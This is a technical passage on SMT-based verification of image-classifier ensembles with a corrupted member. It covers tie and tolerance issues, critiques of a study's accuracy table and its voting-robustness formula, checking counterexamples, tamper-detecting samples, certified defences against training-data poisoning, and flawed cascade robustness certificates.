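When C and R disagree, F must agree with one of them if there are only two classes, but with ten digits all three ensembles can predict different digits. For any number of classes, if F always agrees with R and R always agrees with C, then F always agrees with C. Any two UNSAT verdicts therefore imply the third, provided that they cover the same input region and the same voting rule.

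One UNSAT verdict is not enough, because F and R can agree while C disagrees with both. This happens between 0.45 and 0.55, where F and R agree everywhere and the usual leave-one-out check would return UNSAT. Between 0.61 and 0.65, F and C agree and R disagrees with both.

In the remaining case, a dead member that gives every class the same logit on every input replaces the corrupted one. It adds the same number to all of R's totals, which doesn't change the predicted class, so C and R agree everywhere and the leave-one-out check returns UNSAT for any input region. F still disagrees with both between 0.6 and 2/3. An ensemble can therefore pass the study's leave-one-out check even though the fault has changed its predictions.

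By the contrapositive, if F and C disagree on an input, R must disagree with at least one of them there. Running R on a counterexample from the model-failure check shows whether removing the corrupted member would restore F's prediction.

### Ties and the tolerance

The argument from two verdicts to the third assumes that every ensemble predicts exactly one class. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos et al., 2022) ensures this by giving a tie to the class with the lower number. Always choosing the same top class is then an equivalence relation, so the order of the two networks doesn't matter, and if network A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C.

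The study's query has no such rule. It is SAT if some input has a top class in the first ensemble that another class strictly beats in the second. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) defines a violation between two networks in the same way. The result can depend on which ensemble comes first. Suppose the input region in the example runs from 0 up to and including 3/7, where A and B tie in C. With C first, B counts as a top class at 3/7 and trails in R by 5/7, so the query is SAT. With R first, A is the only top class throughout and never trails in C, so the query is UNSAT. Kovács and colleagues do not state which ensemble comes first in their leave-one-out query.

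The tolerance causes a less obvious problem. Eleftheriadis and colleagues warn that approximate notions of equivalence need not carry over from pair to pair, and a tolerance of 0.001 makes these checks approximate. One might expect two errors below 0.001 to add up to less than 0.002. They can be far worse. Take a single input on which A leads B by 1 in F, trails by 0.0005 in R and trails by 10 in C:

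- F against R is UNSAT, because A trails in R by less than the tolerance.
- R against C is UNSAT, because B is the top class in both.
- F against C is SAT, because F's top class trails in C by 10.

This can happen only where R's two highest totals are within 0.001 of each other. Setting the tolerance to zero in the first query prevents this, since UNSAT then means that F's top class is the sole top class in R. But, as before, any tie then gives SAT, so the method only works for input regions without ties.

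### The verdicts

As in the model-failure check, verdicts exist only for the three designs without convolutions, which account for 600 queries. Kovács and colleagues report that most were SAT and some were UNSAT, but again do not give the counts.

Both checks ran on the same ensembles. If an ensemble passed both, F agrees with C and C agrees with R, so F also agrees with R, apart from ties and the tolerance, and removing the intact first member would have been harmless. The solver logs would show whether any ensemble passed both, but the bar charts do not, because they give separate totals for each check.

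The label "absolutely robust" is wrong for ensembles that pass the leave-one-out check, as the dead member shows. Passing means only that the corrupted member has no effect on the prediction. The ensemble may still have lost that member's useful contribution when the fault occurred.

The unstated input region is at least as much of a problem here. If it contained all images, the earlier argument about ties would require the corrupted member's logits for the two digits to be less than 0.001 apart at every tie. This is very unlikely for a network trained to tell seven digits apart.

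### The "LOO Drop" column

The study's test results include a "LOO Drop" column, which Kovács and colleagues describe as the impact on accuracy of leaving out a single model, and an "Acc. Drop" column, which gives F's accuracy minus C's. In all 20 rows with a corrupted member, the two values are equal in size but opposite in sign. For linear networks trained without 0, 1 and 2, for example, they are 0.00140 and −0.00140.

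The authors treat this as a finding, writing that it shows the four remaining members to be "just as strong" as the full five. The inference works if LOO Drop is C's accuracy minus R's, because that difference can equal C's accuracy minus F's only if R and F are equally accurate.

The results are inconsistent if LOO Drop is F's accuracy minus R's, the more natural meaning of a drop. R's accuracy for the linear networks would then range from 92.68% to 92.73%, depending on which digits the corrupted member had missed. But R's accuracy cannot vary, because the tests always replaced the first member, so R consists of the same four intact members whichever digits are missing.

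The authors' reading therefore needs F and R to match to the fifth decimal place in all five designs. With 100 ensembles and 10,000 test images there are a million predictions per design, and one unit in the fifth decimal place is ten of them. (The match may be coarser for the three designs without convolutions. Of their 15 printed accuracies, 14 end in a zero, which suggests rounding to four places.)

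Even a match to the nearest whole image would be surprising. Suppose each design has just 20 test images on which only one of F and R is right, and that F and R are equally likely to be the one that is right on each image. The chance of an even split is then about 18% in one design and about 1 in 6,000 in all five.

The table suggests a simpler explanation, that the accuracy drop and LOO Drop were both calculated from the same two unrounded accuracies. In six of the 20 rows, the accuracy drop differs in its last digit from the difference between the printed accuracies. For the convolutional networks with 32 filters and a corrupted member trained without 0, 1 and 2, for example, subtracting the printed accuracies gives −0.00014, but the table has −0.00013. This is normal if the authors subtracted before rounding. In all six rows, LOO Drop has the same last digit as the accuracy drop.

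The rows without corruption also fit this, with a LOO Drop of zero for four designs and −0.00001 for the fifth. No predictions changed in the three designs without convolutions, even for the linear networks, where swapping in a corrupted member changed about 1% of predictions. Removing a real member from 100 ensembles would almost certainly have changed some predictions. Most likely, these rows come from comparing F with itself, and LOO Drop is the accuracy drop with the subtraction reversed.

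If so, nobody measured R's accuracy, and the study does not support the claim that four members are as good as five. The claim may still be roughly true. The argument about gaps above shows that, under probability averaging, removing one member cannot change the prediction for an image where F's gap is larger than 0.2. F's average gaps guarantee that this holds for at least 80% of the test images for the linear networks and 97% for the convolutional networks with 32 filters. The real agreement is probably much higher, but these minimums are far too low to establish equal accuracy. Running R on the test images would show whether the claim is true, and the trained networks are in the public archive.

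Kovács and colleagues also expected the column to help predict the solver's verdicts, and suggest that a small LOO Drop often goes with UNSAT. Every value in the column is below 0.2 percentage points, yet most of the leave-one-out queries were SAT. Even a correctly measured drop would predict the verdicts poorly, because most changed predictions don't show up in accuracy, and a single changed prediction is enough to make a query SAT.

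## What a counterexample shows and how to test it

A SAT verdict comes with an assignment of values to every variable in the query. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) proves that the values assigned to the input variables form an input that violates the property. The model-failure query for ensembles with 64 hidden ReLUs has 1,632 variables. Of these, 784 are pixels, which form the counterexample image when arranged in 28 rows of 28. The other 848 are sums, ReLU outputs, logits and totals, all of which follow from the pixels.

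The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but Marabou rounds numbers. The 848 values may therefore differ slightly from what the networks compute, so anyone testing a counterexample should keep only the pixels and recalculate the rest.

### Re-running the input

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, follows the same principle. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a tool that claimed a violation was supposed to supply an input and the network's outputs for it. Some tools omitted the outputs, and others gave outputs that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running trained networks. The organisers discarded all the claimed outputs, ran each input through ONNX Runtime and judged the counterexample by the result. When two tools disagreed, the tool claiming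 a violation bore the burden of proof. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one, such as a false counterexample, lost 150.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers tightened the rule a year later. Earlier editions had allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small amount, which can change the correct answer. Suppose the input region in the three-member example runs from 0 to 0.4285. C's total is 0.0005 at the upper end, so F and C agree throughout and the query is UNSAT. A tolerance of 0.001 on the input would admit x = 0.4295, where C's total is −0.0065 and the ensembles disagree. The 2026 rule therefore allows no tolerance on inputs. If the recomputed output misses its constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't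 use its counterexample to penalise another tool's UNSAT answer. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

An ensemble counterexample also needs to be tested under the deployed system's voting rule, because the query may have used a different one. For the digit ensembles, this means running all six original networks with softmax restored and averaging their probabilities. The disagreement may disappear in this test. At x = 0.43 in the three-member example, F and C disagree only under the logit sum.

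The re-run should also record how far the winning class leads in each ensemble, to catch false SATs caused by near-ties. Repeating the calculation at higher precision shows roughly how large the rounding errors are, and both leads should be well above them. Saving the input as an ordinary image file adds coarser rounding, because the file stores only 256 grey levels. Rounding to the nearest level moves each pixel by up to 1/510, and these shifts can add up over 784 pixels. If the disagreement disappears after this rounding, a system that reads only such files will never receive the solver's exact counterexample.

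### Why the image may show no digit

A counterexample can pass all these checks and still look like random noise, which is how an ensemble can keep its test accuracy even when the solver returns SAT. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that their solver constructed its counterexamples rather than drawing them from the dataset.

Xie and colleagues ran Marabou on digit classifiers, using images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. They searched for any image that a network assigned to a given class with low confidence. The results were often random noise, and the researchers could not identify any that resembled the original dataset.

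For the linear ensembles, one can predict part of this from the query if the region contains all images. Once the solver has chosen a pair of digits, ten constraints apply to the totals, nine for F and one for C. Every pixel must also be between 0 and 1. The simplex method normally returns a corner of the set of solutions, and in 784 dimensions a corner is a point where at least 784 constraints hold with equality. At most ten of those can be constraints on totals, so at least 774 pixels must be exactly black or exactly white. The networks' weights determine which pixels are black and which are white, and the query does not require the white ones to form a pen stroke.

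Such an image shows that F and C are different classifiers. But if it contains no digit, neither prediction is correct, and the disagreement reveals little about how well C classifies handwritten digits. The disagreement matters more if strangers can submit any image, because the system may then have to handle noise.

### Asking about more useful inputs

The most common remedy is to limit the region to a small neighbourhood of a real image. The image has a known label, so a counterexample usually shows both that the ensembles disagree and which one is wrong. However, each proof then covers only one neighbourhood, so checking around all 10,000 MNIST test images takes 10,000 queries per pair of ensembles. With the 1,200-second limit that Kovács and colleagues used, that could take up to 139 days on one machine, and the proofs would still not cover a new image outside all the neighbourhoods.

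Another option is to require a minimum confidence. Under the logit sum, F's top digit must then lead every other digit by a larger amount, δ, instead of the 0.001 used to rule out ties. The constraint is still linear, so Marabou can handle it exactly. In the three-member example with δ = 1, F meets this threshold only up to x = 0.4 and from x = 0.8. C agrees with F on both ranges, so the query over the whole interval from 0 to 1 changes from SAT to UNSAT. But F and C still disagree between 3/7 and 0.6. The new query excludes those inputs, although an operator may care about them because F's confidence is low there.

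A confidence requirement doesn't make the images realistic either. In a linear ensemble, the image that gives one digit the largest lead over another is white wherever the first digit has the larger weight and black everywhere else. Raising δ pushes the solver towards images like this, which need not look like digits.

To exclude noise, Xie and colleagues added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. An autoencoder trained on digits tends to reproduce digits well and other images badly. They restricted the query to images that the autoencoder reproduced to within a set error at every pixel, using limits from 0.05 to 0.14. They found the resulting counterexamples much more meaningful, and show two of them. To keep the queries manageable, they shrank the images to a quarter of the usual number of pixels and gave the classifier and the autoencoder one hidden layer of ten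 ReLUs each. An UNSAT verdict covers only images within the error limit, so it doesn't rule out counterexamples among real digits that the autoencoder reproduces badly, such as an unusual 7.

The solver can also search over the inputs of an image generator instead of over pixels. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) defines "realistic" adversarial examples this way, by attaching the classifier to a generative model. *VeriFlow* (2024) uses a type of generative model called a flow, designed for verification, to restrict queries to typical inputs. This can make the search space much smaller. In one benchmark from the 2025 competition, five numbers, one for the distance to a vehicle and four for the surroundings, determine a road image of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. However, the solver then has to reason about the generator as well as the classifier, and *Generate and Verify* (2020) identifies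 the poor scaling of verifiers to large networks as the main drawback of its own generator-based method. The proof also does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce.

### Using an ensemble to judge counterexamples

Even a small change to a real image can produce a counterexample that nobody would call an error. An untidy 0 may already resemble a 6, so classifying it as a 6 after a slight change is defensible. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases false positives and measures how often they occur.

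They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks and three networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each dataset they drew 1,000 random images and let every pixel vary by up to 0.03, and for MNIST they also tried 0.05. An ensemble of separate classifiers, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, replaced a human expert. It accepted every label chosen by at least three of the nine or four of the thirteen, so one image could have several acceptable labels. A counterexample counted as a false positive if the tested network's answer was among them.

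The paper gives false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but each rate matches only one network in one setting. Across all the published counts, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for MNIST (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 for CIFAR-10 (3.4%) were false positives.

For the same network and setting in each dataset, Afzal and colleagues also checked the ensemble's decisions by hand:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
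|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the ensemble | 48 | 12 |
| Of those, confirmed by hand | 35 | 8 |
| Further false positives found by hand | 44 | 27 |
| Total by hand | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

(The paper gives the MNIST total as 12.86%, which is inconsistent with its own counts and with its figure of 88.63% for real errors.) By the human standard, the ensemble missed more than half of the false positives for MNIST and about three quarters for CIFAR-10, so it is a poor substitute for an expert, at least with these thresholds. Lower thresholds would accept more labels, but a single bad classifier could then cause a real error to be counted as a false positive.

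The ensemble was more useful for improving the query. Afzal and colleagues reran the verifier on the same MNIST network and set it to ignore any of the ensemble's acceptable labels for the original image. This time they counted 22 false positives by hand among 682 counterexamples, or 3.2%. The verifier also proved 307 neighbourhoods safe, up from 294.

The model-failure check could apply the same method around a real image, counting a disagreement only if C predicts a digit outside the acceptable set. The judging ensemble should share no members with F or C, since a corrupted member could otherwise help add its own wrong predictions to the acceptable set.

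### Inputs chosen to reveal tampering

Strange images are less of a problem for an owner who wants to know whether someone has altered a deployed ensemble, because any image works if its predicted label changes when a member changes. Lin and Wu (2022), in *Verifying Integrity of Deep Ensemble Models by Lossless Black-box Watermarking*, look for such "sensitive samples" for ensembles that use majority vote. The owner records the intact ensemble's labels for a set of these samples, later sends the same images to the deployed ensemble, and concludes that someone has tampered with it if the share of unchanged labels falls below 1 − ε, where ε is a small threshold.

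They want each sample to change the ensemble's label with probability at least 1 − ε, even if only one member has changed. With three members, as in their experiments, no single image can do this for every member. If all three agree, changing one leaves a majority of two, and if they split two to one, changing the outvoted member does not affect the label. The owner therefore needs a set of images that covers different members.

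The search begins with 10,000 candidate images, either random pixels or images from an unrelated dataset. Lin and Wu make six altered versions of each member and run the candidates through them. A candidate counts as sensitive to a member if at least four of that member's six altered versions label it differently from the original, and the search keeps candidates that are sensitive to at least two of the three members. This criterion selects for changes in individual members' labels, which is easier to compute than the stated objective but different from it. An image on which all three members agree can pass, even though altering one member can never change its majority vote.

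They tested two kinds of alteration: further training, and removing small weights followed by further training. Neither changed the MNIST ensemble's test accuracy much, which was 99.40% before and between 98.80% and 99.50% afterwards. Between 2% and 29% of the candidates qualified as sensitive, depending on the dataset, the alteration and the source of the images.

Lin and Wu report the share of sensitive samples whose label stayed the same, so a lower share means the test works better. With one altered member, it ranged from 47.34% to 99.81%. They do not report a detection rate, the share of tampered ensembles that the test would catch, but the range shows how much that rate would depend on which member was altered. Both extremes come from the same set of 1,052 random images for the MNIST ensemble. When the altered member was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, more than half of the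 labels changed, so ten images picked at random would reveal the tampering about 99.9% of the time. When it was the much deeper ResNet-18, only two labels changed. An owner who sent all 1,052 images and treated any change as evidence would detect the tampering, but an owner who sent 100 of them at random would have only about an 18% chance of detecting it. Images from the unrelated dataset did better than random pixels in 11 of the 12 comparisons with one altered member.

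These results cover only the type of alteration used to choose the samples, so they don't show how well the samples would expose other types.

Most other work on sensitive samples concerns single networks. *VerIDeep* (2018), an early example, modifies ordinary images so that the outputs respond as strongly as possible to changes in the network's parameters. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) places samples near points where several classes are almost tied, and finds that sensitivity increases with the number of classes involved. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents another method that also needs only the predicted label. Lin and Wu argue that methods for single networks can handle an ensemble that averages probabilities, because it behaves like one large network. With all such methods, a dishonest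 host may recognise the samples, which can cancel their advantage over ordinary images, as *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) describes.

A solver's counterexample is an image that two ensembles the user already has label differently, and the user can confirm it by re-running both. A sensitive sample has to work against an alteration the owner hasn't seen, so it reveals the alteration only with some probability. If a sensitive sample's label changes after someone replaces a member, that image is also a counterexample to the claim that F and C always agree. If the model-failure query for a replacement is UNSAT, no image in the region can reveal that replacement through the predicted label, apart from ties and differences below the tolerance.

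An input that exposes one fault may miss another. In the three-member example with summed logits, x = 0.45 exposes the corrupted member, since F predicts A and C predicts B. If the dead member from the leave-one-out check replaces the corrupted member, the ensemble predicts A at 0.45, just as F does. At x = 0.63, the dead member changes the prediction but the original corrupted member doesn't. Testing both inputs would reveal either fault, but would miss a member altered only for inputs above 0.9.

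## Majority vote against any possible corrupted member

The model-failure check covers one known corrupted network at a time. Under majority vote, a single query can cover every possible corrupted network, because a corrupted member has only one vote whatever its weights are.

### How many votes have to change

The vote lead is the number of votes by which the winning class exceeds the runner-up. Replacing one member reduces the lead by at most two. This happens when the original member voted for the winner and its replacement votes for the runner-up, so the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. Removing a member reduces the lead by at most one, because the winner loses at most one vote and no other class gains any.

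With a lead of g, changing t votes therefore leaves a lead of at least g − 2t. The number of votes that must change depends on how the ensemble treats ties:

- g/2 rounded up, if a tie counts as a change
- g/2 rounded down, plus one, if the old winner keeps its place in a tie

The two formulas differ only when g is even. If the software breaks ties in favor of the lower-numbered class, the first formula applies when the runner-up has the lower number, and the second applies when the winner does.

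Kovács and colleagues miscalculate "voting robustness" for majority vote. They define it as the smallest number of members' predictions that must change to alter the ensemble's decision. This is a standard quantity in voting theory called the *margin of victory*, which *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (2012) defines in the same way. But they state that, for majority vote, it equals the vote lead. If seven members vote for one class and three for another, the lead is 4, yet changing three votes turns 7–3 into 4–6. For a unanimous ensemble of ten, the lead is 10, but changing six votes is enough.

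The mistake doesn't show in their own example, where six of ten members vote for the predicted class and, they write, at least two votes must flip. That is correct if the other four members agree with each other and the predicted class wins ties, since the lead and the number of required changes are then both 2. If the other four vote for four different classes, the lead is 5 but only three votes must change. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi et al., 2026) proves the general bound for elections in which the candidate with the most first choices wins: the margin of victory, which is the number of votes that must change, is at most half the lead, rounded down, plus one. The vote lead is the number of members one would have to remove to produce a tie.

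For five members and ten classes, the possible splits are as follows, with the winner's votes first. (The table leaves out five votes for five different classes, where any member can decide the result.)

| Votes | Lead | After the worst replacement | After the worst removal | Does the winner survive any one replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5 | 4–1 | 4–0 | yes |
| 4–1 | 3 | 3–2 | 3–1 | yes |
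| 3–2 | 1 | 2–3 | 2–2 | no |
| 3–1–1 | 2 | 2–2–1 | 2–1–1 | only if it wins the tie |
| 2–2–1 | 0 | 1–3–1 | 1–2–1 | no |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1 | 1–2–1–1 | 1–1–1–1 | no |

The winner has three votes in both a 3–2 and a 3–1–1 split, but it is safer in the second because the other two votes go to different classes. The table assumes that the corrupted member is the one whose corruption does the most harm. In a 3–2 split, corrupting one of the two members that voted for the losing class doesn't change the result, since the winner keeps three of the five votes.

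### One query for every replacement

The query can include the weights of a known corrupted network, but if the corrupted member could be any network, there are no specific weights to encode. The verifier therefore leaves that member out and checks whether the other four can outvote it, whatever it outputs.

Suppose only the first member may fail. If the other four give some class a lead of at least two votes over every other class, the first member's vote can reduce that lead only to one, so the class wins however the first member votes. This includes the original member's vote, so F, C and R all predict the same class. The query should therefore search for an input on which no class has a lead of at least two among the four intact members. If the query is UNSAT, no replacement for the first member can change the prediction anywhere in the input region.

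Four votes can split 4–0, 3–1, 2–2, 2–1–1 or 1–1–1–1. Only 4–0 and 3–1 have a lead of two or more, so the condition is that at least three of the four agree. If any of the five members might fail, at least four of the five must agree. An UNSAT verdict on the query for this four-of-five condition would support Kovács and colleagues' claim about *any* single-model failure, for majority vote and the region in the query.

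A SAT verdict is harder to interpret. It provides an input on which no three of the four agree. On that input, some replacement changes the prediction, except perhaps in a 2–1–1 split, where the tie-break may protect the winner. The replacement can be very crude, such as a network that ignores the image and always votes for 3. But the network that actually failed may vote harmlessly on this input. It makes sense to run the general query first, since it contains four networks instead of six, and to add a known corrupted network only if the verdict is SAT. (Treating the corrupted member's weights as unknowns in the query would also cover every replacement, but that is a much harder problem.)

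### The other two voting rules

The logit sum cannot provide such a guarantee because it puts no limit on a member's influence. On a bounded input region, the four intact members' summed logits are also bounded, so a corrupted member with a large enough bias in its last layer can make the ensemble predict 3 on every image. The general query is therefore always SAT for the rule that Kovács and colleagues verified. If a designer clipped every member's logits to the range from −B to B, a corrupted member could shift the gap between two classes by at most 2B, so the prediction would be safe whenever the other members' combined lead exceeded 2B.

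Under probability averaging, the corrupted member's probabilities can favour another class over the winner by at most 1, so the prediction is safe if the other members' summed probability for the winner exceeds their summed probability for every other class by more than 1. Majority vote has the same condition, with each member's probabilities replaced by 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. Votes are whole numbers, so the prediction is safe if the winner leads every other class by at least two votes among the other members.

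Neither guarantee implies the other. If each of the four intact members gives the right digit a probability of 0.6 and the same wrong digit 0.4, the vote is 4–0 and majority vote is safe. But the summed lead is only 0.8, so a confident corrupted member can change the averaged prediction. If instead two members are almost certain of class A and the other two give B a probability of 0.55 and A 0.45, the vote is 2–2 and the corrupted member can decide it. Averaging is safe in this case because A's summed lead is about 1.8.

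The three-member example shows that a known fault can be much less harmful than the worst possible one. The second member votes for A up to x = 0.5, the third votes for A up to x = 1, and the corrupted member votes for B from x = 0.25 onwards. Under majority vote, F and C both predict A below 0.5 and B above it. The model-failure check from 0 to 1 was SAT for the logit sum, but it is UNSAT for majority vote, provided that every tie goes to the same class.

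A different replacement can do more harm. The second and third members outvote any replacement below 0.5, where they agree, but above 0.5 they disagree and the replacement's vote decides the result. Even the dead member from the leave-one-out check can change F's prediction there from B to A. Its logits are always equal, so it votes for A on every input if the software breaks ties in favor of A.

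Majority vote still protects best in this example. The summed probability lead of the second and third members never exceeds 0.93, so under probability averaging a confident enough replacement can change the prediction on every input from 0 to 1. The same is true of the logit sum.

### Why majority vote is hard to encode

Kovács and colleagues gave the number of possible vote distributions as the obstacle to verifying majority vote. That number increases the computation required, but a solver can still express the voting rule. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) lists majority voting and averaging among the ensemble rules that SMT formulas over linear arithmetic can express.

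A member votes for 7 when its logit for 7 is at least as high as each of the other nine, apart from the tie-break. To describe its vote in general, the query needs a disjunction with one such case per digit. Five members with ten options each give 100,000 vote patterns, which produce only 2,002 distinct counts of votes per digit. The solver needs more than these counts, because a 3–2 count does not identify the three members in the majority, and the solver has to connect each vote to a particular member's logits and through them to the pixels. A model-failure query involves a sixth network, which raises the number of patterns to a million.

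These numbers are a worst case. For inputs close to an image of a clear 7, bound tightening may show that some members can never vote for most of the other digits, which eliminates many patterns at once.

Majority vote is much easier to verify when the correct label is fixed. In a small neighbourhood of an image known to show a 7, the query only has to distinguish members that vote for 7 from those that don't, so four intact members have 2⁴ = 16 possible voting patterns. A member votes for 7 if 7 scores higher than each of the other nine digits, which is a conjunction of nine inequalities, and doesn't if at least one of those digits scores as high as 7 or higher, which is a disjunction of nine.

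If at least three of the four uncorrupted members vote for 7 on every input in the neighbourhood, the ensemble predicts 7 there whatever the fifth member does. This condition fails only if two of the four fail to vote for 7 on the same input, so it can be verified by checking each of the six possible pairs. The guarantee is more useful than agreement between F and C, because both could agree on a wrong digit. It isn't available for the region of all images, which has no single correct label.

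This shortcut treats all votes against 7 as if they went to the same digit. With five members, this makes no difference except in ties, but it can be too strict for larger ensembles. If eight intact members split 4–1–1–1–1, with four votes for 7, then 7 leads by three and wins however the ninth member votes. The shortcut counts four votes for 7 and four against, so it fails to verify the result.

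### Certificates against poisoned training data

So far the number of corrupted members has been an assumption. That assumption can easily fail when the fault comes from the training data, because members of an ordinary ensemble often learn from the same examples, so one mislabelled or malicious image may affect all of them.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, prevent this by training each member on a separate part of the data. A hash function assigns every example to one part. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of members. The assignment depends only on the example, so adding an image can't move any other image to a different part. Training must also be deterministic, so they sort the examples and fix the random seeds. An attacker who adds or removes one example can therefore change only one member.

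The vote arithmetic now gives a certificate for each test image. If the winning class has c as its number and n votes, the prediction survives any s insertions and removals as long as s is no larger than

(n − the runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down,

where a class with a lower number than c counts as having one extra vote, because it would win a tie. A unanimous ensemble of five can withstand two changes to its training data, and a 4–1 vote can withstand one. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, since the altered version may land in another part.

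No ensemble of k members can get a certificate larger than k/2 this way, so Levine and Feizi use far more than five:

| Dataset | Members | Accuracy of the average member | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |

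The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified. With 3,000 members, each member trains on only about 20 MNIST images. Adding members raises the maximum possible certificate but makes each member less accurate, and for CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain.

Later work still counts votes but changes how the members share the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several members on each example, using a fixed pattern that limits how many members one example can affect. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjectured limit on robustness holds, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner.

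A certificate of this kind covers one test image and all small changes to the training data, while a solver query covers a whole region of images and a fixed set of networks. The query for an arbitrary corrupted member could combine the two. If at least four of five members agree on every image in a region, and each member was trained on a separate part of the data, then adding or removing one training example can't change the majority vote anywhere in that region. This guarantee doesn't apply to the networks in the 2025 study, because Kovács and colleagues trained the intact ones on the complete set of digits.

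### Counting label flips member by member

Levine and Feizi's certificate rests on the pessimistic assumption that one bad example can change a member's vote to any class the attacker wants. This is plausible for a member trained on 20 images, but much less so for one trained on 5,000.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, replace this assumption with a calculation. Their attacker can change training labels but not images. For each member and each class, they calculate how many labels in that member's part of the data the attacker would have to flip to make it vote for that class. They then look for the fewest label flips that would change the ensemble's prediction.

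If an ensemble of five members votes four to one for class A over class B, an attacker must change two of the A votes to change the prediction. The vote count alone therefore certifies the prediction against one label flip. But if the four members that voted for A require 3, 7, 7 and 12 flips to change their votes, the smallest successful attack needs 3 + 7 = 10 flips, so the prediction withstands 9.

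More classes give the attacker more options. Moving a vote from the winner to a challenger reduces the winner's lead over that challenger by two. Moving it from the winner to a third class reduces the lead by only one, but may require fewer flips. Moving a vote from a third class to the challenger also reduces the lead by one. The attacker must choose one option for each member, including leaving it alone, so that the total reduction is enough to change the outcome and the total number of flips is as small as possible. This is a version of the *multiple-choice knapsack problem*. Standard dynamic programming solves it here in time quadratic in the number of members.

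The calculation runs once for each challenger and checks only that the challenger overtakes the original winner, not that it beats every other class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this gives the correct minimum. If a third class wins, the prediction has still changed, and the calculation for that class will find a minimum at least as low.

The number of flips per member is calculated for an idealised network with infinitely wide hidden layers. Training such a network is equivalent to using a *kernel method*, which scores a test image by its similarity to the training images. In the simplest version, with two classes, each training image contributes a fixed amount to the score, and flipping its label reverses that amount's sign. The best attack is to flip the largest supporting contributions first. If three images contribute 5, 4 and 3 to a score of 12, flipping the first lowers the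 score to 2 and flipping the second as well lowers it to −6, so changing the prediction takes two flips.

In one CIFAR-10 setting, the median certificate over correctly classified images was 219 label flips with 10 members and 173 with 1,000. In a similar MNIST setting, it was 356 with 12 members and only 82 with 1,200. Vote counting alone could certify at most 5 flips with 10 members or 6 with 12, so nearly all of the protection in the small ensembles comes from the members' own resistance to bad labels.

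The result depends on how the members learn. Both settings use strong regularisation, which makes a model less sensitive to individual labels. When regularisation was increased modestly from a very weak level, certificates at first improved with the number of members, and the trend reversed only beyond a threshold that differed between datasets. Levine and Feizi had already reached higher medians than 219 and 356 on these datasets for label flips, with 392 on CIFAR-10 using 1,000 members and 645 on MNIST using 3,000. They also used different members and a stricter definition of the median.

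The word "exact" in the title also needs qualification. The equivalence with kernel methods is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For finite networks, the difference shrinks as the width grows. With more than two classes, finding the exact number of flips that wins a member's vote for a given class is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate upper and lower bounds, which largely coincide in their experiments. An ensemble certificate based on the lower bounds is still valid, though it may be slightly too cautious.

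A single model of the same type trained on all the data had significantly higher certified accuracy than the ensembles. Splitting the data limits how many members an attacker can affect with one label, but it leaves each member with fewer good examples to outweigh a bad one. Whether splitting helps evidently depends on how robust the members are to begin with.

### When members' guarantees do not combine

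The knapsack calculation derives a guarantee for the ensemble from its members' guarantees. This doesn't work for every way of combining members. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports an error in a popular method called a *cascade*.

A cascade queries its members in a fixed order. Each member returns a prediction and, where possible, a certificate that its prediction stays the same for every input within distance ε of the given one. The cascade returns the first certified prediction and treats that member's certificate as a guarantee for the whole cascade. If no member has a certificate, the cascade returns the last member's prediction without a guarantee.

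Suppose there are two members, one input x, and ε = 0.1. The first member predicts A below 0.5 and B above it, and the second predicts A up to 0.9. At x = 0.55, the first member is too close to its boundary to have a certificate, but the second has one, so the cascade predicts A and certifies this prediction as robust. At x = 0.62, which is only 0.07 away, the first member is far enough from its boundary to have a certificate for B, so the cascade predicts B. The cascade's robustness certificate is therefore false even though both members' certificates are correct, because they don't cover changes in which member's prediction the cascade uses.

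Mangal and colleagues attacked existing cascades of two to seven networks. On one MNIST cascade, they found a nearby input with a different prediction for 88.87% of the test images that the cascade had classified correctly and certified. Another had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.33%, but it kept the correct prediction under attack for only 11.17% of the test images. Its best single member had a valid certified accuracy of 95.54%. False certificates were less common on the CIFAR-10 cascades, at between 2.7% and 17.7% of the images.

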